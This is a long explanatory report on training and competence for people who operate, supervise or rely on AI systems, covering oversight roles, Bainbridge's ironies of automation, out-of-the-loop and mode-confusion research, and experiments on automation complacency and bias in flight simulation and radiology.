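# Training and competence requirements for people who operate or oversee AI systems

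## Who operates, supervises and relies on AI systems, and what competence means

Rules on training and competence for people who work with AI systems set out what those people must know and be able to do, how they learn it and who checks it. An AI system here means software that derives its outputs, such as predictions, recommendations, text or steering commands, from patterns in data, whereas older software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Hospitals use AI systems to mark suspicious areas on scans, and employers use them to score job applicants. In both cases, somebody has to notice when the output is wrong and respond.

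Pilots, ships' officers and reactor operators have worked under licences and repeated tests for decades. Most people who work with AI systems have nothing comparable, though lawmakers have started to ask for it in general terms. The European Union's AI Act lists competence, training and authority as separate requirements for people who oversee high-risk systems. What each requirement means in practice depends on whether a person operates, supervises or relies on the system.

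### Three roles

Since 1 December 2025 a person in a German control centre may drive a car on public roads over a wireless link, under a five-year trial that the law firm Bird & Bird's *Germany* summarises. A Berlin car-sharing service plans to bring rental cars to customers' doors this way, according to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*. The remote driver watches live video, steers and brakes. She is an operator: a person who sets a system to work and controls it while it runs. She keeps that role if the car normally drives itself and she takes the wheel only where its automation reaches a limit. (The AI Act uses "operator" differently, for the companies and other bodies that make, supply or deploy a system.)

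Supervisors are people assigned to watch an AI system or check its output, with the power to correct or stop it. For automated vehicles that drive themselves within an approved area, German law provides for a "technical supervisor" who sends the vehicle information from a distance. *Forschungsbedarf Teleoperation*, a German report on research needs in this field, separates this remote assistance from remote driving, in which a human directly controls the vehicle's motion. The technical supervisor's role is closer to that of a radiologist whose hospital uses an AI tool to mark possible bleeding on head scans. The radiologist compares the marks with the image and can ignore them or change the report.

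A relying user is a person who acts on an AI system's output without being assigned to supervise the system. For example, an office worker asks a chatbot whether her company may end a supplier's contract at thirty days' notice, then sends a termination letter based on the answer. She may be the only person who sees the answer before it has an effect, so her lack of a formal role does not make an error less harmful.

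The roles are not sharply separated, and people often move between them. The office worker becomes an operator when she gives an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) access to her mailbox and tells it to chase unpaid invoices. In a single day, the radiologist may supervise the scan tool, rely on a chatbot's answer about a drug dose, and operate her car's lane-keeping system on the drive home. Her skill at supervising the scan tool is little evidence of her competence in the other two roles.

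### Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight

The supervisor's role itself needs to be divided. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 research seminar, is the fullest recent attempt. It places the work, the AI system and the people who use it in a "task layer", with an "oversight layer" around it. Operators and relying users belong to the task layer, and supervisors to the oversight layer. People in the oversight layer all repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding, and either intervening or leaving things alone.

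Real-time, systemic and compliance oversight differ in what people examine and how much time they have. In real-time oversight, a person catches a single bad output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns that only show up across many cases, then recalibrate or retrain the system or change the procedure around it. In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might use patient reports to demand that the developer retrain the model.

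People in these layers need different abilities. In the head-scan case, Gaube and colleagues expect the reporting radiologist to be expert at reading scans and to understand how the tool fails. Senior radiologists and safety teams, who review alert rates and clusters of overrides weekly or monthly, need skills in audit and incident investigation. Regulators and compliance officers need to know the approved uses and the rules. A radiologist who never misses a bleed could still not notice that the tool does worse on images from one scanner, because she sees only her share of the cases.

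The framework's hiring example shows the risk of not defining who does what. An AI system scores recorded job interviews. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and these errors lower scores. The hiring manager checks individual applicants, a technician watches the scores of whole groups, and compliance officers judge whether a reported pattern is unfair. Writing down these duties exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. The researchers tried their template on four such cases, which is decent evidence that it helps people find gaps in a plan but doesn't yet show that organisations using it prevent more harm.

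One person can hold more than one of the framework's roles. A radiologist, for example, can be both user and overseer of the same tool. This is convenient, but it can create conflicting duties. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes an HR manager who must invite only the best candidates and also guard against unfairness by the ranking system. If the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, her two duties conflict, and more skill would not resolve the conflict.

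### Competence, and what people mistake for it

Competence is the demonstrated ability to do a task to a set standard under working conditions. Sterz and colleagues define it more loosely, as knowing what to do to accomplish a task and being able to do it. The ability has to be demonstrated because an employer or a regulator can observe it only when someone exercises it. It has to be demonstrated under working conditions because a radiologist who finds every error in a quiet room may miss some at the end of a night shift.

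The standard of competence depends on what the organisation wants from the person. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three aims, each harder than the last: the person only has to take over when the system fails, she has to find errors and decide whether to override them, or she and the system together have to do better than either would alone. The third aim requires her to leave correct outputs alone as well as fix wrong ones. A test of it therefore needs to include correct outputs, because a supervisor who overrides everything would pass a test that contains only errors.

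Training may produce competence but does not guarantee it. Section 10 of Germany's remote-driving rules, the *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), contains a serious syllabus of eleven items, including data-link delay and how to compensate for it, video faults, workload, and taking over and returning control. Yet under the same section, a person counts as capable of remote driving once she has taken part in this training, which her employer, the vehicle's keeper, provides. The section describes the training as serving to prove safe driving, but it sets no test or pass mark. A keeper may well test its drivers thoroughly, but attendance alone would satisfy the wording.

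A qualification records that someone met a requirement on a certain date. One requirement for remote drivers is to have held an ordinary licence for the vehicle class for three years without a break. This is a sensible proxy for experience, but a person can hold a licence that long and hardly drive.

Authority is the power to intervene, which an employer grants and a person cannot learn. AI literacy is the general skills, knowledge and understanding needed to use AI in an informed way and to be aware of its risks. It is broader but shallower than competence in a task. An office worker who knows that chatbots can invent facts has some AI literacy, but she may not be able to tell when a chatbot's answer about a particular contract is wrong.

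### Three hard cases

A well-trained hospital supervisor who reliably finds errors in tests still cannot prevent harm if the rules forbid her to stop the system. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight: power to affect the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Competence is not one of the four. It makes a person more likely to meet them, but it cannot supply a power that the employer withholds. Sterz and colleagues also warn of "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an intervention that others in the workplace ignore by default. An unattractive option, such as halting a production line, is still a real one, but a supervisor who has to write a report every time she overrides the system may come to treat overriding much like a pseudo-option.

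Withholding authority from supervisors may also reduce their competence. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on oversight in which a drone crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. This finding is suggestive at most, because it concerns how knowledgeable participants felt rather than how they scored on a test. A supervisor who is never allowed to intervene also gets no practice at intervening, and nobody can observe at work whether she does it well.

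The second supervisor is still qualified, because her certificate is valid, but she has not practised for two years. Her competence is now unknown, and she may have lost a lot or very little, depending on the skill. She has lost currency, meaning competence shown recently enough for others to presume that it is still there. With AI systems, currency can lapse because the person's skill fades or because the system changes, since developers retrain models and performance drifts as the data changes. Even a supervisor who had worked on the old version every day of those two years would need to show that she is competent with the new one. The sensible response is to test the second supervisor before she returns to duty, and to retrain her if she fails.

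The third has had no training and performs well. If she has shown that she can do the task to the standard under working conditions, she is competent, but her record alone may not show this. Suppose the scan tool is right in 98 cases out of 100. A supervisor who accepts every output without looking will also be right in 98 cases, so her record will look excellent even though it reflects only the tool's accuracy. To assess her, the hospital has to see what she does with the other two cases, or plant errors of known kinds among the correct outputs. An untrained person who passes such a test has a good claim to the job. A year without incident is not enough to establish that claim, whether or not the person has been trained.

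### Four parts of competence

The hard cases suggest dividing competence into four parts, because a person can have some and lack others. The parts are knowledge of the task, knowledge of the particular system's limits and failures, skill in checking and intervening, and keeping both knowledge and skill up to date. The examples below about the remote driver come mainly from the training syllabus in the Bundesgesetzblatt, and those about the radiologist mainly from the head-scan case in Gaube and colleagues, while the office worker usually has no syllabus.

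| | Remote driver | Radiologist with a scan tool | Office worker with a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the task | Driving in traffic, darkness and bad weather | Brain anatomy, signs of disease, the patient's history | Enough about contracts to find an answer odd |
| Knowledge of this system | Causes of delay on the link; video faults | Weakness on blurred images, after surgery, and on unfamiliar scanners | Fluent false answers; no access to the signed contract unless she supplies it |
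| Skill in checking and intervening | Compensating for delay; taking over and returning control | Comparing marks with the image; overriding; getting a second opinion | Opening the contract; asking a lawyer before sending the letter |
| Currency | Recent drives with this vehicle | Recent practice, including since the last software update | Recent use since the provider changed the model |

Knowledge of the task and knowledge of the AI system are often held by different people. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* that employers usually give oversight either to domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or to oversight experts, who have learned to detect AI failures. A domain expert who moves into oversight already knows the task but may know very little about the system.

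Checking well takes more than applying knowledge. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a problem of picking signals out of noise, and ask whether the relevant cue is available, whether the person notices it, and whether she interprets it correctly. Training can help people notice and interpret cues. If the interface hides the cue or shows it too late, even a highly skilled supervisor will fail, and her employer would be wrong to record that as incompetence.

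### From advice to monitored action

How much each part of competence matters depends on how far the system acts alone. The least autonomous systems only give advice. A scan tool, for example, marks a region, but the radiologist still reads the image and makes the diagnosis. The radiologist mainly needs knowledge of the task, plus enough knowledge of the tool to decide how much weight to give its mark.

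In more automated arrangements, the system prepares the whole result and a person approves it before it takes effect, as when the tool drafts a report and the radiologist signs it. The radiologist then has to find errors and omissions in finished work, and the time available for each item becomes critical. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists did this kind of checking in place of lecturers. They had twenty minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about fifteen seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about using the system's known strengths and weaknesses to decide where to look, and they asked for a clearer account of their role and of what the system could do. The workshops were small and these findings are participants' impressions, but with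 so little time per answer, people who approve an AI system's work need skill in choosing what to check.

In the most automated cases, the system acts and a person monitors it. An automated insulin pump adjusts its own dosing from a glucose sensor while the wearer checks the readings several times an hour and can give a manual dose, do a fingerstick test or switch the automation off. The wearer must notice problems unprompted, understand what the pump is already doing, and act in time, so skill in intervening and keeping skills current matter most. Gaube and colleagues add that wearers have to consider their own capacity to think at that moment, which is hard because low blood sugar impairs thinking. Handling the pump perfectly in the clinic shows competence under clinic conditions, which differ from those in which the wearer will need it most.

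## How automation changes the work a person must be trained for

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued, with examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, that automation can increase the training a person needs, because it takes away the easy part of the job and leaves the hard part, which the person then hardly ever practises. The same may be true for someone whose insulin pump adjusts its own doses, even though she has less to do each day than someone who doses by hand.

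### Bainbridge's argument

Designers automate the tasks they can specify and leave a person the ones they cannot think how to automate. That person may end up with an arbitrary collection of tasks and little support. The work usually consists of monitoring the automation and stepping in when it fails, either by taking over or by calling someone more experienced. Bainbridge calls the person who does both an operator. In this report's terms, that person is a supervisor for most of the shift and becomes an operator when something breaks.

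Taking over from automation is hard because something has usually gone wrong by then, and the ordinary control actions may not work. Bainbridge concludes that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. The operator is likely to have neither, and manual skills may have faded. After a clumsy correction, the operator cannot easily tell whether the next odd reading comes from the fault or from the correction. The operator also lacks a current picture of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over from automation in a hurry has no time to do this and must make decisions with very little information.

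Bainbridge thinks that part of monitoring is impossible. People's attention drifts when little happens, so the plant needs alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making people keep a written log does not help much, since they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A person also cannot check the computer in real time by redoing its work, because the employer installed it to decide faster and take more into account than a person can. The person can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable, and if human judgement was too weak to make those decisions, it is unclear what standard to judge them by. A supervisor who approves an AI system's ranking of a thousand loan applications is in much the same position.

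An ordinary shift gives no practice in either job. People develop knowledge of how a process behaves by using that knowledge and seeing the results, and Bainbridge expects those who only hear it explained in a classroom to understand and remember little of it. She reports a worry that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of staff who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. She concludes that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need a person, "may need the greatest investment in human operator training".

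Bainbridge also argues that training should teach general strategies for diagnosing faults as well as set responses, because people cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen. Written procedures cannot cover every case either, so she finds it ironic that employers train people to follow instructions and then keep them in the system to provide intelligence.

Bainbridge supports her argument with small studies and observations from industrial plants, but she ran no experiment to test the whole of it. Some steps in the argument are more certain than others. It is nearly true by definition that rare events give operators little practice, but how badly people monitor automation and take over from it, and whether training would fix this, are empirical questions.

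### How often a person meets a rare failure

Suppose an automated system has a failure that requires human intervention about once in 10,000 operating hours, and one person attends it for 1,500 hours a year. She will meet the failure on average once every 10,000 ÷ 1,500 ≈ 6.7 years. If failures occur at random and at a steady rate, the chance that she meets none is e^(−0.15), or about 86 per cent, in a given year and about 22 per cent over ten years. In a team of 100 people with ten years' service each, about 22 would never have faced the failure they are there to handle.

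This assumes that all failures are alike. If there are ten kinds, equally common and each needing a different response, she meets any one kind about once in 67 years, which is longer than a career. Making the system ten times more reliable has the same effect. Even a person who meets a failure gets only one attempt at handling it, then waits years for another. Operators therefore learn less from experience as automation improves, which is why Bainbridge links the need for training to the success of the system.

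Her employer can learn more from failures, because an organisation with 200 such people accumulates 300,000 hours a year and should expect about 30 of them. It can record each failure, work out which responses succeeded, and let staff who have never met one practise on these cases, for example in a simulator. Unless it shares the lessons beyond the people who were on duty, most of its staff will learn nothing from these failures.

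The calculation applies to very reliable systems, and many AI systems are much less reliable. A radiologist whose scan tool is wrong in 2 cases out of 100 may meet an error every week. Bainbridge allows for such systems, noting that people get plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it when alarms are frequent. But the radiologist learns from the tool's errors only if she notices them or somebody tells her later. Otherwise, she comes away believing that the tool was right.

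### Why monitoring is difficult

Bainbridge bases her claim about attention on the work of the British psychologist Norman Mackworth. In his best-known test, people watched a pointer step round a blank dial for two hours and pressed a key whenever it made a rare, irregularly timed double jump. They missed more of the jumps after the first half-hour. Bainbridge infers that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for much longer than half an hour when very little happens. Her word "impossible" is too strong for this test, since Mackworth's watchers still caught most of the jumps, but the decline matters if the missed signal is a reactor fault.

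If even motivated people lose attention, a course that urges them to stay alert will probably achieve little. Shorter watches and good alarms are more promising. Another common suggestion is to give people more to detect, but Bainbridge warns against making the computer fail more often to achieve this, because people would stop trusting it. The warning also applies when a hospital plants errors to test a supervisor. The hospital should tell her afterwards which errors were planted, or she will misjudge how often the tool fails.

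People who have been monitoring a task instead of doing it can be slower or less effective when they have to intervene, even if they have watched the screen the whole time. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris demonstrated it in 1995 by having students make navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules written by specialists, at several levels of automation. When the program failed, students who had left the decisions to it were slower to decide for themselves and understood the situation less well than those who had kept a part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference to passive processing, meaning that people who only watch a choice being made take in information differently from people who have to make it.

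Evidence from driving suggests that the effect of automation depends heavily on what people do with the attention it frees. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) reviews research on systems that only keep a set distance from the car ahead and on systems that let the driver do other things. With both, drivers who took up a non-driving task were less aware of the traffic around them than people driving manually. For partly automated cars, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the literature as mixed, with some studies finding a marked rise in glances away from the road and others no clear change in workload compared with manual driving.

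Office work with AI can produce the same passivity. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?*, argue that decision aids designed to support a person's analysis often replace it, and that the decision-maker gradually becomes a passive supervisor. They did not measure this effect, but their argument fits what Endsley and Kiris found. For example, a lawyer who reads an AI system's summary before the contract has let the summary determine what to look for.

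People can also misunderstand what an automated system is doing even when they are attentive and involved. Many automated systems have modes, which are settings that change how the system behaves or what a control does. Mode confusion occurs when a person believes the system is in one mode but it is in another. For example, an office worker may think her AI agent is saving payment reminders as drafts when it is already sending them, and base her later decisions on that mistake.

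In 1994, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied mode confusion among airline pilots in a simulator. Their flight scenario included events that tested whether the pilots understood the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along a programmed route, and could keep track of its behaviour. The pilots made the system work in standard situations, and an examiner who watched only that part of the flight would have passed them. But the scenario also exposed gaps in their understanding that could hurt their performance in an unusual situation with little time.

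Training can teach people which modes a system has and what makes it change from one to another. However, Mumaw argues in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) that the main job of human factors specialists, who fit equipment to the people using it, is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and the result is still unsafe. Starting with the interface seems right, because a clear "sending" label would protect an office worker even after she had forgotten a lesson about modes. Training is needed for whatever a reasonable interface cannot make obvious.

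### Does more automation make failures worse?

Individual experiments on these effects disagree, so researchers have tried to combine their results statistically, in meta-analyses. Onnasch led the best-known one in 2014, covering 18 experiments, and Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which is higher when the system does more of a given step, and when it goes beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions. The lumberjack effect, named after the idea that taller trees fall harder, is the prediction that more automation improves results while it works and worsens them when it fails.

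The researchers could not calculate average effect sizes, the usual method, because the pooled experiments reported their results too differently. Instead, they ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated the rank correlation between the degree of automation and each measure. A correlation of +1 means that the measure rose with every step up in automation, and −1 means that it fell with every step.

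| Measure | Experiments | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The signs of the correlations match the lumberjack effect, but only the first result is strong. The fall in workload was borderline, and two experiments found that workload rose with automation. Of the eleven experiments on awareness, four showed no effect and two showed an improvement. The correlations measure how consistent the direction of an effect was, not its size, so a correlation of −0.34 could represent a delay of half a second or half an hour.

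The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared systems giving information with systems that also chose an action. The correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, so it deserves caution. It is consistent with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, though, and gives a practical reason to examine closely the step from a tool that marks a scan to one that drafts the report. An organisation that expects people to take over after a breakdown has grounds for leaving some of the choices to them.

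The 18 experiments provide limited evidence about training. In all but four, the participants were students who had only just learned the task, and none of the experiments gave people practice with automation failures beforehand. The meta-analysis therefore describes what happens to people with little preparation, and leaves open how far preparation would help.

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the idea on highly trained people, using licensed nuclear operating crews in a full-plant simulator. Eight crews carried out procedures by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. In each scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and later disturbances made it a threat to the plant until the crew blocked it by closing a second valve. The crews' awareness rose with the degree of automation,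 although it had been predicted to fall. Their workload and handling of the failure did not change measurably.

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues object that the study tested a stuck valve rather than a failure of the procedure system, which kept working and might well help a crew deal with a broken valve. They add that the study had no measure of routine performance for comparison, and that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference. They also criticise the awareness questionnaire, which asked crews how important various plant readings were, because a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Finally, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased, and Wickens and colleagues think this deserved more weight.

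The objection about the valve is good if the aim is to test the lumberjack effect as its proponents define it. It matters less to an employer deciding how to train a crew, because one of the main reasons for having a crew is to handle plant faults that the automation cannot resolve. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that researchers define automation failure too narrowly or too broadly. They also answered the complaint about numbers by adding data from two more scenarios, and again found no effect on response time or performance. The criticism of the questionnaire seems harder to answer, so the finding that awareness improved is less secure than the finding that performance did not decline.

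Other evidence from realistic work is also somewhat reassuring. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe et al. simulated a complex control job and found that people reported less workload with more automation, even in disrupted phases. Performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments on simple systems can be used to predict performance in complex ones, because they believe the two differ in kind. Wickens and colleagues do not go that far, but they accept that the meta-analysis included few real operators and that whether it applies to real workplaces is an open question.

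The crews' training may explain the nuclear result. Licensed crews know the plant well and work from practised procedures, whereas a student who loses the expert system has little else to rely on. The experiment had no untrained crews for comparison, so it cannot confirm this. If the explanation is right, the result supports Bainbridge's advice on training, even though it is evidence against a universal lumberjack effect.

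### If automation makes work safer, why train people more?

Commercial flying became much safer over the decades when airlines automated it, and the meta-analysis's results for routine conditions also favor automation. If automation prevents more errors than it causes, a critic can fairly ask why anyone should spend more on training the people who remain.

An example with invented figures shows that both sides can be right. Suppose that crews flying by hand face 100 dangerous events in a million hours and mishandle 1 per cent of them, causing one accident. Automation then deals with 90 of the events. The other 10 reach crews who are out of practice and mishandle 5 per cent of them. The accident rate halves to 0.5 per million hours, although crews are now five times as likely to mishandle an event that reaches them. Training that brought them back to 1 per cent would cut the rate further,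 to 0.1. No one can tell from the overall safety record whether that training would be worthwhile.

Another weakness of the aviation record as evidence against training is that airlines kept retraining and retesting their licensed pilots as they automated their cockpits. The record therefore shows the results of automation combined with training, and there is no comparable set of airlines that automated and stopped training. An employer who cites aviation to justify giving an AI system to untrained staff is relying on results from very different conditions.

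Accident records also show that these problems affect experienced professionals, not only students in laboratories. Gawron's 2019 list of automation-related aircraft accidents and incidents has 26 entries. In one later classification, 58 per cent of them involved people who were out of the loop or had lost track of the situation, and 38 per cent involved someone selecting the wrong mode or disengaging the system by accident. The list contains only events in which automation played a part, so it cannot show how often automation prevented an accident.

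The objection does limit Bainbridge's conclusion. In the invented example, better training prevents 0.4 accidents per million hours. If the automation improved until a hundredth as many events reached the crew, the same training would prevent 0.004 accidents per million hours, and the money might do more good elsewhere. The case for training is stronger when a failure can cause more harm and weaker when failures are rarer, so more automation cannot justify more training indefinitely. Bainbridge allows for this by writing "may".

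Training is also not always the right remedy. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) extends Bainbridge's idea of irony, a solution that makes a problem worse, to the human factors field's own reliance on training and procedures. Training supervisors could make a problem worse if their employer then felt free to keep giving them a job that nobody could do well. Bainbridge herself recommends automatic shutdown wherever stopping is simple and inexpensive. For failures that unfold within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If none is possible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she says nobody should build the plant.

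The argument that automation requires more training applies only when a system cannot simply stop, as with an aircraft in flight, and fails slowly enough for a person to make a difference. An organisation that relies on someone to take over in these cases has to give them practice outside their ordinary work, because the better the system is, the less practice that work will provide.

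## Relying too much on a system's output

When an autopilot disconnects, the crew usually knows it has to act. Errors by AI systems often come without warning because they look just like correct output. A tool that marks bleeds on medical scans may miss one, or a chatbot may state the wrong notice period as fluently as the right one. The person using the system is in charge the whole time, but whether the error does harm depends on how closely she checks the output and how far she defers to it.

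### Checking too little and deferring too much

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often or less carefully than its reliability warrants. A complacent radiologist hardly looks at the areas of a scan that the tool left unmarked. Automation bias means giving automated advice too much weight. A radiologist with this bias may look at the right spot, see what looks like a bleed, and dismiss it because the tool did not mark it. Her report omits the bleed in both cases, so researchers need other evidence, such as a record of where she looked, to tell which fault caused the error.

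People can avoid complacency without checking every output. Suppose a tool makes errors in 2 outputs out of 100, and a two-minute check catches half of them. A supervisor who checks all 100 spends 200 minutes to prevent one error. That is worthwhile if the error is a missed brain bleed, but not if it is a misspelt street name in an internal memo. Someone who checks only a sample of the memos is not complacent, even when a misspelling gets through.

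Researchers also classify errors by what the system did. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as an alert for a fault that does not exist. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. Complacency and bias can each lead to both kinds of error. For example, a pilot who obeys a false alert without looking at the gauge has made an error of commission through complacency.

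### The flight simulator experiments

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first experimental evidence of how complacency affects performance, in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Across two experiments, 40 people worked on a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the gauges for faults, and they had to catch any fault the routine missed. The routine detected a constant share of the faults for some participants, while for the others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability were catching substantially fewer of the missed faults than the others.

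*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, describes an experiment in which 24 adults steered, managed fuel and watched gauges for faults with the help of an automated routine. The routine's reliability stayed constant for one group and varied for the other. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block, of which the routine caught 14 at high reliability and 9 at low reliability. The researchers warned everyone that it would miss some. After the first 40 minutes, the variable group was catching over 80 per cent of the faults the routine missed, while the constant group's rate stayed low. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the whole job by hand. They also steered and managed fuel equally well, so the variable group had not neglected its other tasks to watch the gauges. In the last 20 minutes the researchers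 switched the routine off. The constant group's detection rate improved but remained below the variable group's.

The constant group may have been complacent, or it may have been sensibly saving effort. The instructions told people to focus on steering and fuel once the routine took over the gauges, so some neglect of the gauges was obedience. But both groups heard the same instructions, so obedience doesn't explain the difference between them. Within the constant group, people whose routine missed seven faults per block detected about the same share of those faults as people whose routine missed two. Anyone adjusting their checking to the routine's reliability would have watched the worse routine more closely. The subgroups were small, so this evidence suggests complacency but doesn't settle the matter. The researchers' explanation, which draws on the psychologist Ellen Langer, is that people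 form an early view of a device that always behaves the same way and then stop revising it.

When the participants in the 1993 paper had only the gauges to watch, they caught the faults that the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. This kind of complacency therefore seems to occur only when other work competes for attention. An employer creates that competition by adding supervision of an AI tool to an already full job. Making supervision a person's only task does not fully solve the problem, since Mackworth's watchers had a single task and still missed more signals after half an hour.

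Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known experiment on automation bias in 1999. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes how 80 students did a similar set of flight tasks. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, the aid handled 88 correctly, stayed silent on 6 and gave a wrong instruction on 6. The researchers told the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right.

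| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events, of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | none given |
| Correct responses, of the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, although they could have caught each one by glancing at the gauge or map. Overestimating the aid does not explain this, because the students knew it was fallible and on average thought it announced 81 per cent of events, when it actually announced 94 per cent. Students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and map to the aid made more errors of both kinds.

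In a follow-up experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs and found no measurable difference in either kind of error. The second student in each pair also had multiplication problems to solve, so the result is weak evidence against using a second person whose only job is to check. The setup does resemble many workplaces, where the colleague who is supposed to double-check has other work to do.

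The participants were students earning course credit, with nothing at stake if the simulated aircraft missed a waypoint. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) nevertheless treated the gap between students with and without the aid as cause for alarm about cockpit design. The bottom row of the table complicates that reading, because the students with the aid did better overall.

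### Radiologists and wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3 and 24.8 per cent for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3 and 45.5 per cent for very experienced ones.

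These drops combine the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones, and perhaps a difference in how hard the images were. The experiment compared mammograms with right suggestions to mammograms with wrong ones, and did not report how the radiologists would have rated either set without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the AI system was simulated, that no patient depended on the ratings, and that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far above that of systems in clinical use. The high error rate could bias the result in either direction. For example, radiologists who keep seeing errors may grow suspicious, in which case they would follow a more reliable tool's rare errors even more often. The experiment shows that experienced radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them at work.

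An eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) did include an unaided comparison. Sánchez reports that the readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity, the share of cancers a reader finds, was 71 per cent unaided and 39 per cent with the AI. These were errors of omission, whereas the radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment mostly risked errors of commission. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade news report, the readers also looked at the missed cancers less often and for less time. This points to complacency more than to bias, because it suggests that many readers never examined the cancer closely enough to form an opinion that the AI could change. The 32-point drop is a rough estimate at best, because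 the study had only ten readers and the researchers deliberately filled the set of cases with AI errors.

In a newer study, experience protected people much better against wrong AI estimates. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 radiology residents on 15 invented breast cases, each with a right or wrong AI estimate of the cancer risk. Early-stage residents chose the correct next step in 77.3 per cent of cases with right estimates and 45.3 per cent of cases with wrong ones. Residents who had finished their breast-imaging rotation scored almost the same on both, at 90.7 and 89.3 per cent. Their median trust rating for the wrong estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 for the early-stage residents.

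These trainees resisted wrong advice, unlike the very experienced radiologists in the BI-RADS experiment. One plausible reason is that the trainees read written descriptions of the images. Somebody had already found and described the abnormality, so a trainee who knew the guidelines could see that the AI's estimate did not fit. A radiologist with only the image has to find the abnormality herself and has less to check the AI's suggestion against. If that is right, competence protects people best where it gives them an independent way to check the output. The study is too small to test this, and it compared groups that differed in years of training as well as in the rotation. General knowledge of AI does not give the same protection. Doctors who had completed an AI-literacy programme still reasoned worse when a language model gave them wrong advice.

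Some statistics on automation bias sound worse than they are. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI. That percentage doesn't show whether the AI increased or reduced their total errors. If a tool cut a group's errors from 40 to 22, and bias caused 10 of the 22, the share would also be 45.5 per cent, even though the tool had helped.

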